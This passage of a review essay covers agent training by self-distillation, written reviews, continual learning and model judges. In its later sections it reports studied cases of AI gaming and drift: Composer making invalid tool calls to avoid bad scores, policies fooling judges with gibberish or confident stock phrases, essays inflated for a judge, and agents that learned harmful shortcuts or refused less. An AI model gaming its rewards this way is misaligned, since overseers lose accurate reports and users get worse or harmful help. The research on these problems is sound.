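| Training | Retail, % | Airline, % | WebShop, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 12.0 | 21.8 |
| Self-teacher reads the immediate response | 30.4 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Self-teacher reads a successful demonstration | 22.5 | 8.5 | 17.4 |
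| GRPO, eight attempts per task | 33.2 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| HINT, one attempt per task | 34.9 | 19.6 | 68.8 |

HINT's lead on the retail tasks is about two of the 115 test tasks, which Liu and colleagues call small. On WebShop the lead is 3.8 points. Results were similar with a 30-billion-parameter model, at 50.1% against 47.9% on retail and 79.9% against 76.3% on WebShop. The safest reading is that HINT matched GRPO with an eighth of the attempts. Reviewing and re-scoring also take time, so computing time on the retail tasks fell by only about half, from 9.60 to 4.87 GPU-hours.

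The retail tasks are also fairly easy conditions for an outcome reward. At a pass rate of 27%, a pass-or-fail result carries about 0.84 bits, close to the maximum of one bit, if all the tasks are equally hard. Liu and colleagues made the conditions harder by limiting the number of turns in training, so that most attempts ran out of turns. GRPO then levelled off while HINT kept improving. This tests the argument from information per episode better than the headline result does, because the argument concerns tasks on which success is rare.

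### Finding the mistake that mattered

One of the researchers checked 75 of the model's diagnoses by hand. About 59% were correct, 9% were partly correct, 17% were wrong, and 15% contained nothing useful. The agent improved even though roughly a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty.

A written review that is right two times out of three can be useful or nearly useless, depending on how training applies it. HINT can tolerate the errors because a wrong diagnosis only shifts the self-teacher's probabilities on one turn. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the agent to write the suggested actions, it was trained to imitate the bad suggestions too, and retail success reached only 29.1%. Converting the self-teacher's disagreement into a single score per turn gave 31.4%.

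The hand check gives a limited picture of how well models find the decisive error. The person checking saw the episode only up to the turn in question, along with the immediate response and the diagnosis, so they could judge whether a comment was right about its own turn but not whether that turn decided the outcome. The recurring faults are worrying for longer tasks. Some diagnoses blamed the latest turn when the agent had gone wrong earlier, and some showed hindsight bias by criticising the agent for not using information that only became available later.

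Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one may make a model's reflections more accurate. When RetroAgent's model reviewed only a failed shopping attempt, GPT-4o judged that 8.8% of its lessons contained invented claims. The figure was 3.8% when the model could compare the failure with a successful attempt. A stronger reviewer should also help, since GPT-5.2 was much better than a small model at finding mistakes in logic puzzles. But very hard tasks lack a successful attempt to compare with, and the records the models reviewed were only a few pages long.

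### Why a successful demonstration made the agent worse

Performance fell most when the self-teacher had the most information. Liu and colleagues gave it a complete successful episode of the same task, produced by another model, and the success rate on retail tasks fell from 27.2% to 22.5%. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp. In the demonstration, she gives her email address and the agent uses it to look her up. In the student's episode, she has given her name and postcode, so the agent should look her up by name. A self-teacher that sees the demonstration may still favour the email tool, because the demonstration uses it next. Training then teaches the agent to act on information it doesn't have. The problem grows with the number of turns, because two good episodes can soon reach completely different situations.

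HINT avoids most of this by passing on the review's conclusion without the later actions. Liu and colleagues' explanation fits the results, since the same kind of training helped when the self-teacher was given only the immediate response. But the demonstrations also came from a different model, so differences in style could have contributed.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, report the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. On the retail tasks, giving the self-teacher the correct solution and the outcome lowered success from 35.7% to 30.6%, while giving it only the environment's responses raised success to 36.8%. (Their figures for Qwen3-4B, untrained and with these two self-teachers, are identical to those for HINT, so they probably don't provide a separate check.)

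### Keeping the reward in charge

Self-distillation can also fail in a way that an average score hides. Ding, Xin and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Keep Policy Gradient in Charge*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent at Amazon on airline customer service. SDPO lowered its overall success from 43.8% to 31.7%. Success rose from 69% to 92% on requests for information, but fell from 27% to zero on tasks that required the agent to change something, such as making or cancelling a booking, because it had stopped using its tools.

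GRPO reached 58.3% on the same test, but the comparison is rough because the SDPO run used different settings and more training steps. The collapse is still clear enough, since the agent could do some of these tasks before SDPO training.

Ding and colleagues responded with a method in which the reward decides whether to reinforce an attempt and text decides only where to put the emphasis. They call it Sibling-Guided Credit Distillation (SGCD). An outside model from the Claude family compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then writes notes on which steps helped and where the failures went wrong. The agent's own model re-scores each attempt with these notes in its prompt. Where the notes change its predictions a lot, the software increases the size of the usual GRPO advantage A:

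new advantage = A × W, with W between 1 and 2

W is never negative, so a misleading note can put too much weight on the wrong token, but it can't turn punishment into reward.

On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete tasks across simulated apps, SGCD scored 45.6% and GRPO 42.9%. On a harder set of tasks, they scored 27.0% and 24.7%. When Ding and colleagues replaced SGCD's weights with a uniform multiplier of the same average size, its score on the first set fell to 43.8%, so choosing where to put the emphasis added a little under 2 points. Training the agent to imitate the note-reading model directly scored 38.2%. Each result comes from a single run, and the imitation method was not tuned, so the small differences may not hold up in further tests.

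Privileged Bayesian Self-Distillation, or PBSD, applies the same principle to agents that search the web. Instead of notes, it uses the correct final answer. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, start from the idea that a good episode should make the correct answer more likely. This is hard to calculate directly, but Bayes' rule turns it into something the model can compute:

p(answer | question, episode) / p(answer | question) = p(episode | question, answer) / p(episode | question)

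The right-hand side measures how much more likely the model would be to produce this episode if it already knew the answer. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its turns, so its logarithm splits into one score per turn:

s = log p(turn | history, answer) − log p(turn | history)

If knowing the answer makes a particular search twice as likely, s = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. PBSD then multiplies that turn's advantage by 1.1 if the episode succeeds and by 0.9 if it fails, so a sensible search is penalized less in a failed episode. PBSD never adjusts an advantage by more than 10%.

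The adjustments are small but seem to help. On 300 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, a 30-billion-parameter agent scored 29.8% before reinforcement learning, 32.3% with GRPO and 35.8% with PBSD. Ordinary self-distillation with the answer in view scored 30.2%. The result depends on the settings, though. PBSD ignores turns whose scores are close to zero, and without that filter it scored lower than GRPO on a separate set of validation questions (34.9% against 38.3%).

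When the reward still controls the update, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and SGCD discards such groups. These methods make GRPO's credit assignment more precise, but the agent can't learn from a task it has never solved, and the chance to do so was much of the appeal of using text.

Guo and colleagues found a way to get more from text without any reward. They trained the agent to predict how the environment would respond to each of its actions, alongside ordinary self-distillation. Results for Qwen3-8B were:

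| Training | τ-bench retail, % | AppWorld, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Self-distillation on the environment's responses | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| Self-distillation and prediction of the responses | 43.2 | 35.7 |

Training on prediction alone lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on retail tasks from 27.2% to 20.1%, but it improved the agent's self-teacher. When shown the environment's response, the self-teacher succeeded 30.1% of the time without prediction training and 46.7% with it, presumably because an agent that knows what its tools do can make more sense of their replies. Guo and colleagues' result fits well with Song and colleagues' experiments, where predicting critiques worked. It also suggests that plain self-distillation may work poorly on these tasks because the self-teacher has trouble understanding the feedback. If so, the reward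 is one of several remedies.

### The lengths tested and the lengths in the argument

Ord's argument concerns episodes of about a million output tokens, and eventually projects that last weeks. The experiments used far shorter episodes:

| Method | Limits on one episode in training |
|---|---|
| ERL | 8 moves in the puzzles, 5 turns in HotpotQA |
| Training on critiques | two answers and one critique |
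| HINT | about 10 turns on average, at most 512 generated tokens each |
| SGCD | 30 turns, with 16,384 generated tokens in total |
| PBSD | 300 turns, with 64,000 tokens of context |

In the HINT study, GRPO generated about 420,000 tokens for every 128 attempts, or roughly 3,300 per attempt. Ord's figure of a million tokens is about 300 times that. PBSD had the longest episodes of these methods, but its limit of 64,000 tokens also covers the web pages the agent read, and it used the correct answer without a written review. Among the methods with a written review, SGCD had the longest episodes, at about a sixtieth of Ord's figure in generated tokens, and a separate model wrote the review.

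By this argument, rare success and long episodes should both cause trouble, but these experiments provide much more evidence about rare success. Models learned with ERL on Sokoban, with critiques on logic puzzles, and with HINT under a tight turn limit, even though outcome rewards gave them little to learn from. Language made the biggest difference on tasks the model almost always failed at first, provided it could understand the feedback. AIME is the exception, and it shows why the model needs to understand the feedback.

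PBSD offers a little evidence about the effect of episode length. Tian and colleagues trained the agent with 64,000 tokens of context, then tested it with 256,000. GRPO had improved the agent on three search benchmarks but lowered its score on BrowseComp, which needs the longest searches, from 44.7% to 40.1%. PBSD raised that score to 46.2%. GRPO gives every turn the same credit, which may do harm when episodes get long. But PBSD's improvement over the starting model was only 1.5 points, and one benchmark can't establish a trend.

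Longer episodes would also change how much computation a review takes. HINT runs its self-teacher separately for every turn, with everything up to that turn in the prompt. This means processing about five and a half times the length of the record for 10 equal turns, and about 500 times for 1,000 turns, unless the software reused its work on the parts that the prompts share. But running the attempt takes a growing share of the total resources when a task lasts hours or days, so needing one attempt where GRPO needs eight could save considerably more than half of them. That saving depends on the model still being able to identify, a thousand turns later, which early decision was the mistake.

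## Learning continually from work after release

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience on the job, after the main training has ended. To get better at month-long projects, a model has to learn from the few attempts it makes at them, because a company won't repeat such a project a thousand times so that the model can practise. The model can keep what it learns in its context window, in written notes or in its weights, but all three have serious drawbacks.

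### Where a model can keep its experience

A model can use information in its context window without any training. As it reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the KV cache, which lets it use those details later in the session. Patel works out the size of this memory in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each token it reads. Its weights amount to about 0.075 bits for each token in its training data, 35 million times less. This probably helps to explain why a model gets so much more out of a page in its context than a page in its training data. But at that rate, a million tokens of experience would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights, and every user would need a separate cache. Newer designs compress the cache,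 but the model still loses the experience when the session ends.

Written notes are much smaller, and commercial products already use them. An advertisement on Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes Grok Bot, an assistant that uses a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits to rough cuts of interviews. But notes lose whatever the writer leaves out, and Patel's saxophone example suggests that some skills can't be written down.

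The weights take up the same space however much the model learns, and the model doesn't have to reread anything. But training takes compute, and nobody can easily delete a bad lesson afterwards. Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, because a network uses the same weights for many skills. If a company trains a model only on its invoices, each update changes the weights to improve invoice processing, and the training loss doesn't measure whether the model's French gets worse. Developers can mix in older training data or penalise large changes to the model, but the first takes more compute and the second slows new learning.

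### Tasks that nobody can replay

In the June essay, Patel argues that models will eventually have to learn in this third way. Reinforcement learning works well on programming, partly because a program can check the result and partly because a thousand agents can attempt the same task at once, each with an identical copy of the software. Patel calls such tasks "grindable". Buying something online is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept going through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour.

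A court case, an election campaign or a new business can't be copied and rerun with one decision changed, and its result may take years. GRPO can't train a model on such a task, because it needs several attempts from the same starting point.

Some of the most useful information appears only after release, such as how a particular company works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's compute goes to serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model.

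The essay proposes capturing some of this information with self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked with someone for a week and still has the whole week in its context. This "veteran" copy becomes the self-teacher, and training moves the predictions of the base model, which doesn't have the week in its context, towards the veteran's. In Patel's scenario for late 2027, the user gives a thumbs up or down at the end of the week, and a thumbs up starts the training.

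The one-bit reward would then only determine whether to learn from the week, and the lessons would come from the record. This would avoid the limit in Ord's argument, but a thumbs up doesn't show that the veteran drew the right conclusions. The week may have gone well despite a bad habit, which training would pass on. The scheme also leaves out failed weeks, although models in several of the earlier experiments learned a good deal from failures.

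### Learning three skills in turn

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that self-distillation can add skills without erasing old ones. Its method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which uses no reward, closely resembles SDPO and OPSD. The self-teacher receives an expert's demonstration for the task and an instruction to answer in its own way, then re-scores one attempt by the student.

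The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, software tool use and medical reasoning, then tested it on six general benchmarks to see what it had forgotten. SDFT did better on the new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and it was the only method that didn't significantly damage older abilities. In another experiment, they trained one model on all three skills in sequence. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with fine-tuning, its performance on a skill dropped quickly once training moved to another.

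Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that learning from the self-teacher requires a smaller change in the model's behaviour. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of examples alone and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration still left its behaviour fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

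They also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, about 200,000 tokens in total:

| Method | Fully correct answers, % | Indirect questions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might be "Which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025?", which doesn't mention a particular disaster. SDFT's score of 98% suggests that the model could use the facts, not just repeat them. Showing the model the right article still worked slightly better than any kind of training. The researchers had also expanded the articles into a set of questions and answers about five times as long, so the model wasn't learning from a single reading.

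SDFT took about 2.5 times as much compute as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with SDFT than with fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points. Some student models began answers with phrases like "Based on the text", though they had been given no text. Most importantly, the models learned from expert demonstrations. Patel has in mind learning from user conversations, which Shenfeld and colleagues leave to future work.

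### Longer sequences and stronger models

Wang and colleagues later found more forgetting when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. With SDPO and a frozen self-teacher, the model's mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before any training to 9.9% at the end. When the self-teacher followed the student more quickly, the model's scores collapsed to almost zero after the third stage. With GRPO, the model learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

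Wang and colleagues found that SDPO changed the weights considerably more than GRPO did. This counts against Patel's suggestion that self-distillation, like reinforcement learning, changes only what it needs to. It isn't a direct test of SDFT, because SDPO's self-teacher learns from feedback and the model's own successes instead of an expert. The student learns from situations that arise in its own attempts, but the self-teacher determines what it learns there, which may include changes in wording or format unrelated to success.

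Some of the damage is repairable. In the model they had trained on mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues kept only the strongest components of the weight changes and halved them. The model's score on logic puzzles recovered from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original 81.6%, and it kept most of its gain in mathematics.

Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *iSDFT*, tested SDFT on four models and two tasks. They point out that small changes can add up. If each update multiplies a token's odds by 1.02, a token that starts at 1% probability reaches about 35% after 200 updates. Their version limits how far each update moves towards the self-teacher and penalises drift from the original model. It learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of eight cases and matched it in the other. It also kept 73% of the scores on older abilities within half a point of the original model's, compared with 52%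 for the best alternative.

Models that reason at length are harder to train this way. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five of them on mathematics, with full solutions in the self-teacher's prompt. All five got worse on competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Learning from a larger model raised the smallest model's average from 37.2% to 39.2%, but when the larger model was given the solutions, the average fell to 35.0%. So the solutions themselves seem to have caused the decline. Scores fell less when the self-teacher was given only the final answer.

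That fits a result from Shenfeld and colleagues, who used medical answers without worked reasoning. SDFT raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, which Kaur and colleagues also tested, from 31.2% to 43.7%. It is less encouraging for Patel's proposal, because the record of a week's work contains far more than a final answer.

Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a mathematical reason why less information might be safer. They represent reasoning as a path with many easy steps and a few difficult jumps, and assume that pretraining has already taught the easy steps. Fine-tuning on a worked solution changes the model at every step, including easy steps that other tasks also use. If the self-teacher's hint lists only the jumps, self-distillation changes only those. The proof also assumes that related tasks never need different jumps from the same point. In practice,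 somebody would have to pick out the few decisions that mattered, and a model reviewing a week of its own work may not do that reliably.

Companies that train models for customers also have trouble with forgetting. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report by 张 from September 2026, covers a discussion in which Charlie O'Neill, a researcher at the AI company Baseten, told Patel that repeated small updates for a single company cause catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred rounds, with both fine-tuning and on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment trained only three skills in sequence, far fewer than the hundreds of updates O'Neill described.

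Millidge, who also took part, said that a model eventually stops improving with further training, so developers have to start again with a new base model. A company would then have to train the new model on anything it had trained into the old one, whereas it could transfer notes immediately.

### What Cursor learns from its users

Cursor, which makes programming tools, already updates a model from real use. In an account from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer, its coding model:

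1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the weights.
4. The company tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

A full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they could add up if a company repeats the cycle several times a day.

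Composer learns from many users' sessions rather than a few episodes from one user. If a session averages 50,000 tokens, two billion tokens would come from 40,000 sessions. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, which is plausible because the gains are small. If 10% of messages express dissatisfaction, reliably detecting a 3% relative fall in that rate, to 9.7%, would take about 155,000 messages for each version. A programmer who sends 50 messages a day would need more than eight years to write that many. Cursor's earlier system, Tab, learns from over 400 million requests a day, according to Patel, and all of them train it to predict which edits users accept.

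Patel wrote in June that he hadn't seen a model learn different things for different users in this way. Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations when it published its account. In September, O'Neill was still using Composer as his example of learning from deployment.

The loop also turns each user's response into a reward, so an explanation of what went wrong seems to affect training only through a number. The model can also exploit flaws in the rewards. Cursor at first discarded attempts with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

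Feedback on Composer's edits usually arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. Rewards will then be sparse in real use too, and a single company has far fewer sessions over which to average out the noise.

### Practising in a simulation

Patel's more speculative answer to the shortage of data is "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation from what it saw at work, practise in it many times, and train on the results. A user might start hours of this practice with a command, whereas today's command only writes a summary. Patel cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a program that probably beats a novice human when both get two hours to learn an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step it takes in the real game, it takes many more in a simulation.

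The model would also learn the simulation's mistakes. Suppose an agent works for a furniture shop, where one customer accepts a voucher instead of a refund. The agent builds simulated customers who accept vouchers 80% of the time, although only 20% of real customers would. Ten thousand practice conversations then teach it to push vouchers. More practice doesn't average the error away, because every conversation contains it. Reinforcement learning may even amplify the error, since it favors whatever earns the most reward, which is often behavior that the simulation rewards too generously.

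Like reflection, practice in a simulation can't reveal anything new about the shop's customers. It can help when the agent knows the rules but hasn't worked out their consequences. For example, an accurate copy of the shop's returns software would let the agent find a faster way to process a refund. Jackson and colleagues say the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so dreaming looks more promising for handling the software than the customers.

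Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed want agents to learn continually but reject this route. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (October 2026), they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator and call synthetic data "a big mistake". That seems too sweeping, given how well simulated programming environments have worked. They are much more hopeful than O'Neill about catastrophic forgetting, which they consider "totally curable" with the ideas behind their own training algorithm.

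### Whether the weights need to change

Some researchers expect that models won't need to update their weights on the job. In Patel's account of this view, people often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, but a future context window might hold those six months of experience. Broad reinforcement learning would teach general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and exploring an unfamiliar problem, and the model would learn the rest by reading.

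In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's earlier essay, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a user can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of examples, let the model look up millions more, build tools for it, and fine-tune it from time to time. He adds that people spend years training employees, but hardly anyone has put that much effort into adapting a model to a job.

Some evidence supports this view. The articles about disasters worked slightly better when placed in the prompt than when trained into the weights. METR's time horizons also grew without the models needing to learn from any particular user, though the tasks were self-contained and so are weak evidence about jobs that depend on knowing one organisation well.

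Patel doubts that the approach will extend far enough. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark could equally mean that developers should train on longer contexts.

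Training is easier to justify for a lesson that many users share, so a lesson that only one company needs may be better kept in a note or in the context, where it can't make the model forget what it had learned.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz quotes, thinks reinforcement learning could come to resemble the way people learn at work. In his view, people adjust when a colleague tells them, or they can see for themselves, that something went well or badly. A model could do the same, using its own judgement as well as outside feedback. Greenblatt says models are worse than people at judging their own work in a way that holds up when training optimises against it, and at learning a lot from each update. He regards both as differences of degree and expects them to shrink.

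This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning is the wrong kind of process, but the differences of degree are large. A method that needs tens of thousands of sessions to learn what a person learns in a few is of little use to a company that has only a few. Reviews and text feedback could narrow the gap by getting more out of each session, provided the model can tell which lessons are true.

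### Patel's change of mind

Patel has since come to expect all this much sooner. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how fast AI has progressed in mathematics. He argues that much AI research, like mathematics, consists of well-defined problems with results that a computer can measure.

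Patel still doesn't think current models can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), from 24 November, he says that they lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve a famous open problem in mathematics but can't be his video editor. However, he now expects automated research to compress years of progress into one year and to produce models without these weaknesses.

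Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, had made much the same argument in reply to Patel's earlier essay, which gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as humans do. Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to produce such innovations sooner. He also pictured a cruder stage before that, in which developers would fine-tune models on recent work every week and eventually every day.

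This argument holds only if automated researchers can test continual learning quickly. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, which takes hours and gives a clear score. A method that improves that score might also help a model learn a new job. But the test leaves out much of what makes the job difficult, such as ambiguous feedback, results that arrive months later, and hundreds of further updates that mustn't erase what the model has already learned.

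## When the model writes its own training signal

A compiler's error message doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its program. But when a model trains on its own diagnosis, the same network produces the output, evaluates it and supplies the training target, so training can reinforce mistakes in the evaluation.

How much this matters depends on what else controls the update. ERL rewards a reflection only when the retry earns a reward. HINT has no such check, although about a third of its diagnoses were wrong or empty.

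Karpathy wanted models to review their attempts, but he gave two reasons for caution. A model trained on a model judge's scores learns to produce nonsense that the judge rates highly, and the text a model writes for itself is much less varied than it seems.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Developers want a score for every step of a long attempt, and the obvious way to get one is to ask a language model. Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000. He described a model that was learning mathematics from a model judge when its reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Nothing like this had appeared in the judge's own training, and the judge happened to give it full marks.

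Any judge with billions of parameters probably has errors like this, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to contain something that wrongly earns full marks. Testing the judge on 500 answers would miss it 95% of the time. A training run that makes 512 attempts per step would come across it about once every 20 steps, and would make it more common each time.

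Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, even though their judge could compare each response with the correct answer. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then trained a new judge on ordinary examples plus 20,000 such phrases marked as wrong, and it rejected nearly all the empty responses they tried. Karpathy expects this kind of retraining to make cheating harder but not end it, because the new judge has its own weaknesses.

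In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model without using correct answers. The model wrote a solution to a school mathematics problem, then read its solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with a reward based on the true answers. But when they kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with phrases like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

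For example, suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 80% for a correct solution and 99% for a wrong but confident one. The rewards are then ln 0.80 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01. The wrong solution gets the higher reward, so training makes it more probable.

Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that raised most of the judges' scores. Showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented it. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why 1% was enough. A phrase that raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% adds about 0.04 to the reward, whereas a wrong answer loses about 6.9 when a judge that has seen the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.1%. The loss from one such verdict can therefore exceed the combined gains from 99 others.

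Other experiments also found early gains followed by problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models were rewarded for agreement among their own answers and eventually learned to be consistent instead of correct. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model learning to predict an environment's responses that could raise its judge's score by adding praise for its own predictions. Its developers based part of the reward on a fixed rule that praise could not influence.

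*RLSR* (2025) is more encouraging. With the most robust of several judging prompts, a model that judged its own solutions to a number puzzle gained about 20%, much the same as with a formal check. With weaker prompts, its reward drifted away from the true one. Self-judging seems to work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, which is true of a number puzzle but rarely of a month-long project.

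A model can learn to raise a judge's scores without improving its work, even when its weights stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds while another scored them. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts, gave scores close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge and the humans was not statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the revision history, and it was smaller with GPT-4.

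This supports using a reviewer with a fresh context, as the mathematics system Rethlas does. A fresh context may not be enough in training, though. Rentschler and Roberts's judges also saw only the problem and the solution, and the model still fooled them after a long enough run.

Scoring by programs is imperfect too. An early version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that repeatedly revise code to improve an easily computed measure of its quality. In 73.8% of the runs on code for graphics processors and 46.8% of those on algorithms, the measure improved without any gain on the real task.

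### A narrow range of lessons

Karpathy also warns against training a model on too many of its own written reflections on what it has read, because this makes the model worse. Each reflection looks reasonable, but ten reflections on the same text are nearly the same. He calls such output "silently collapsed", because no single example reveals the problem, and compares it to ChatGPT having only about three jokes.

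Repetition can narrow the range further by chance. Suppose a model would draw a certain useful lesson in 1% of its reviews. In 100 reviews, the chance that this lesson never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear and the model trains heavily on those reviews, the next batch is even less likely to contain it.

The best evidence I would expect on this comes from stories, not lessons.

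In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between pairs of stories. After 200 steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a separate run on mental health counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Any one of these stories or replies is fine on its own, so the problem shows up only when someone reads many of them together.

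Their remedy uses written feedback. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent attempts and their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can write a penalty for one of them. A judge then checks every new attempt against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

They measured quality with separate benchmarks that played no part in training:

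| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, last 50 steps | Stories, best | Stories, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With written penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. Retraining the reward model on known bad habits did not prevent this, which is what Karpathy predicted about judges in general.

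The experiment is only indirect evidence about self-written lessons, since the narrowing came from which outputs the reward model scored highly. SDPO's loss of variety is closer evidence, because there the model learned from its own successful solutions. A direct test would train a model on its own lessons for many rounds and count how many different lessons remained.

Hübotter blames this kind of trouble on the training method, not the data. After a few updates, the model's earlier text no longer matches what it would write now, and errors build up if it keeps training on that text. Training on fresh attempts avoids the mismatch but doesn't stop the model from repeating itself. Reviews have another advantage over Karpathy's example of thinking about one chapter of a book. Each new episode brings in text from outside the model, so reviews of ten different projects should vary more than ten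 reviews of the same project.

Rewarding variety directly is hard. Karpathy thinks a model trained this way might start using very rare words or drift into a language of its own. He also points out that most users don't need variety, so developers have had little reason to preserve it.

### Agents that drift as they learn

A model can also learn a bad lesson when its reflections are varied and accurate. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past cases and their ratings. The agent behaved well until around round 60. Shortly before that, it had refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. That may well be true, but the shop would not want its agent to act on it.

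They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience favoured a harmful shortcut. In one, an agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but never without the memories. Because the researchers wrote these memories themselves, the figure measures how easily bad experience misleads a model, not how often agents have such experience.

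In another test, a coding agent wrote down strategies from ordinary programming tasks. When these strategies were added to its prompt, the share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Pages of programming advice might make any model more inclined to write code, so it would help to measure the refusal rate with an equally long but unrelated text in the prompt.

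Drift can also get into a model's weights. Shao and colleagues tracked models that invented programming tasks and trained on solving them. The models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score.

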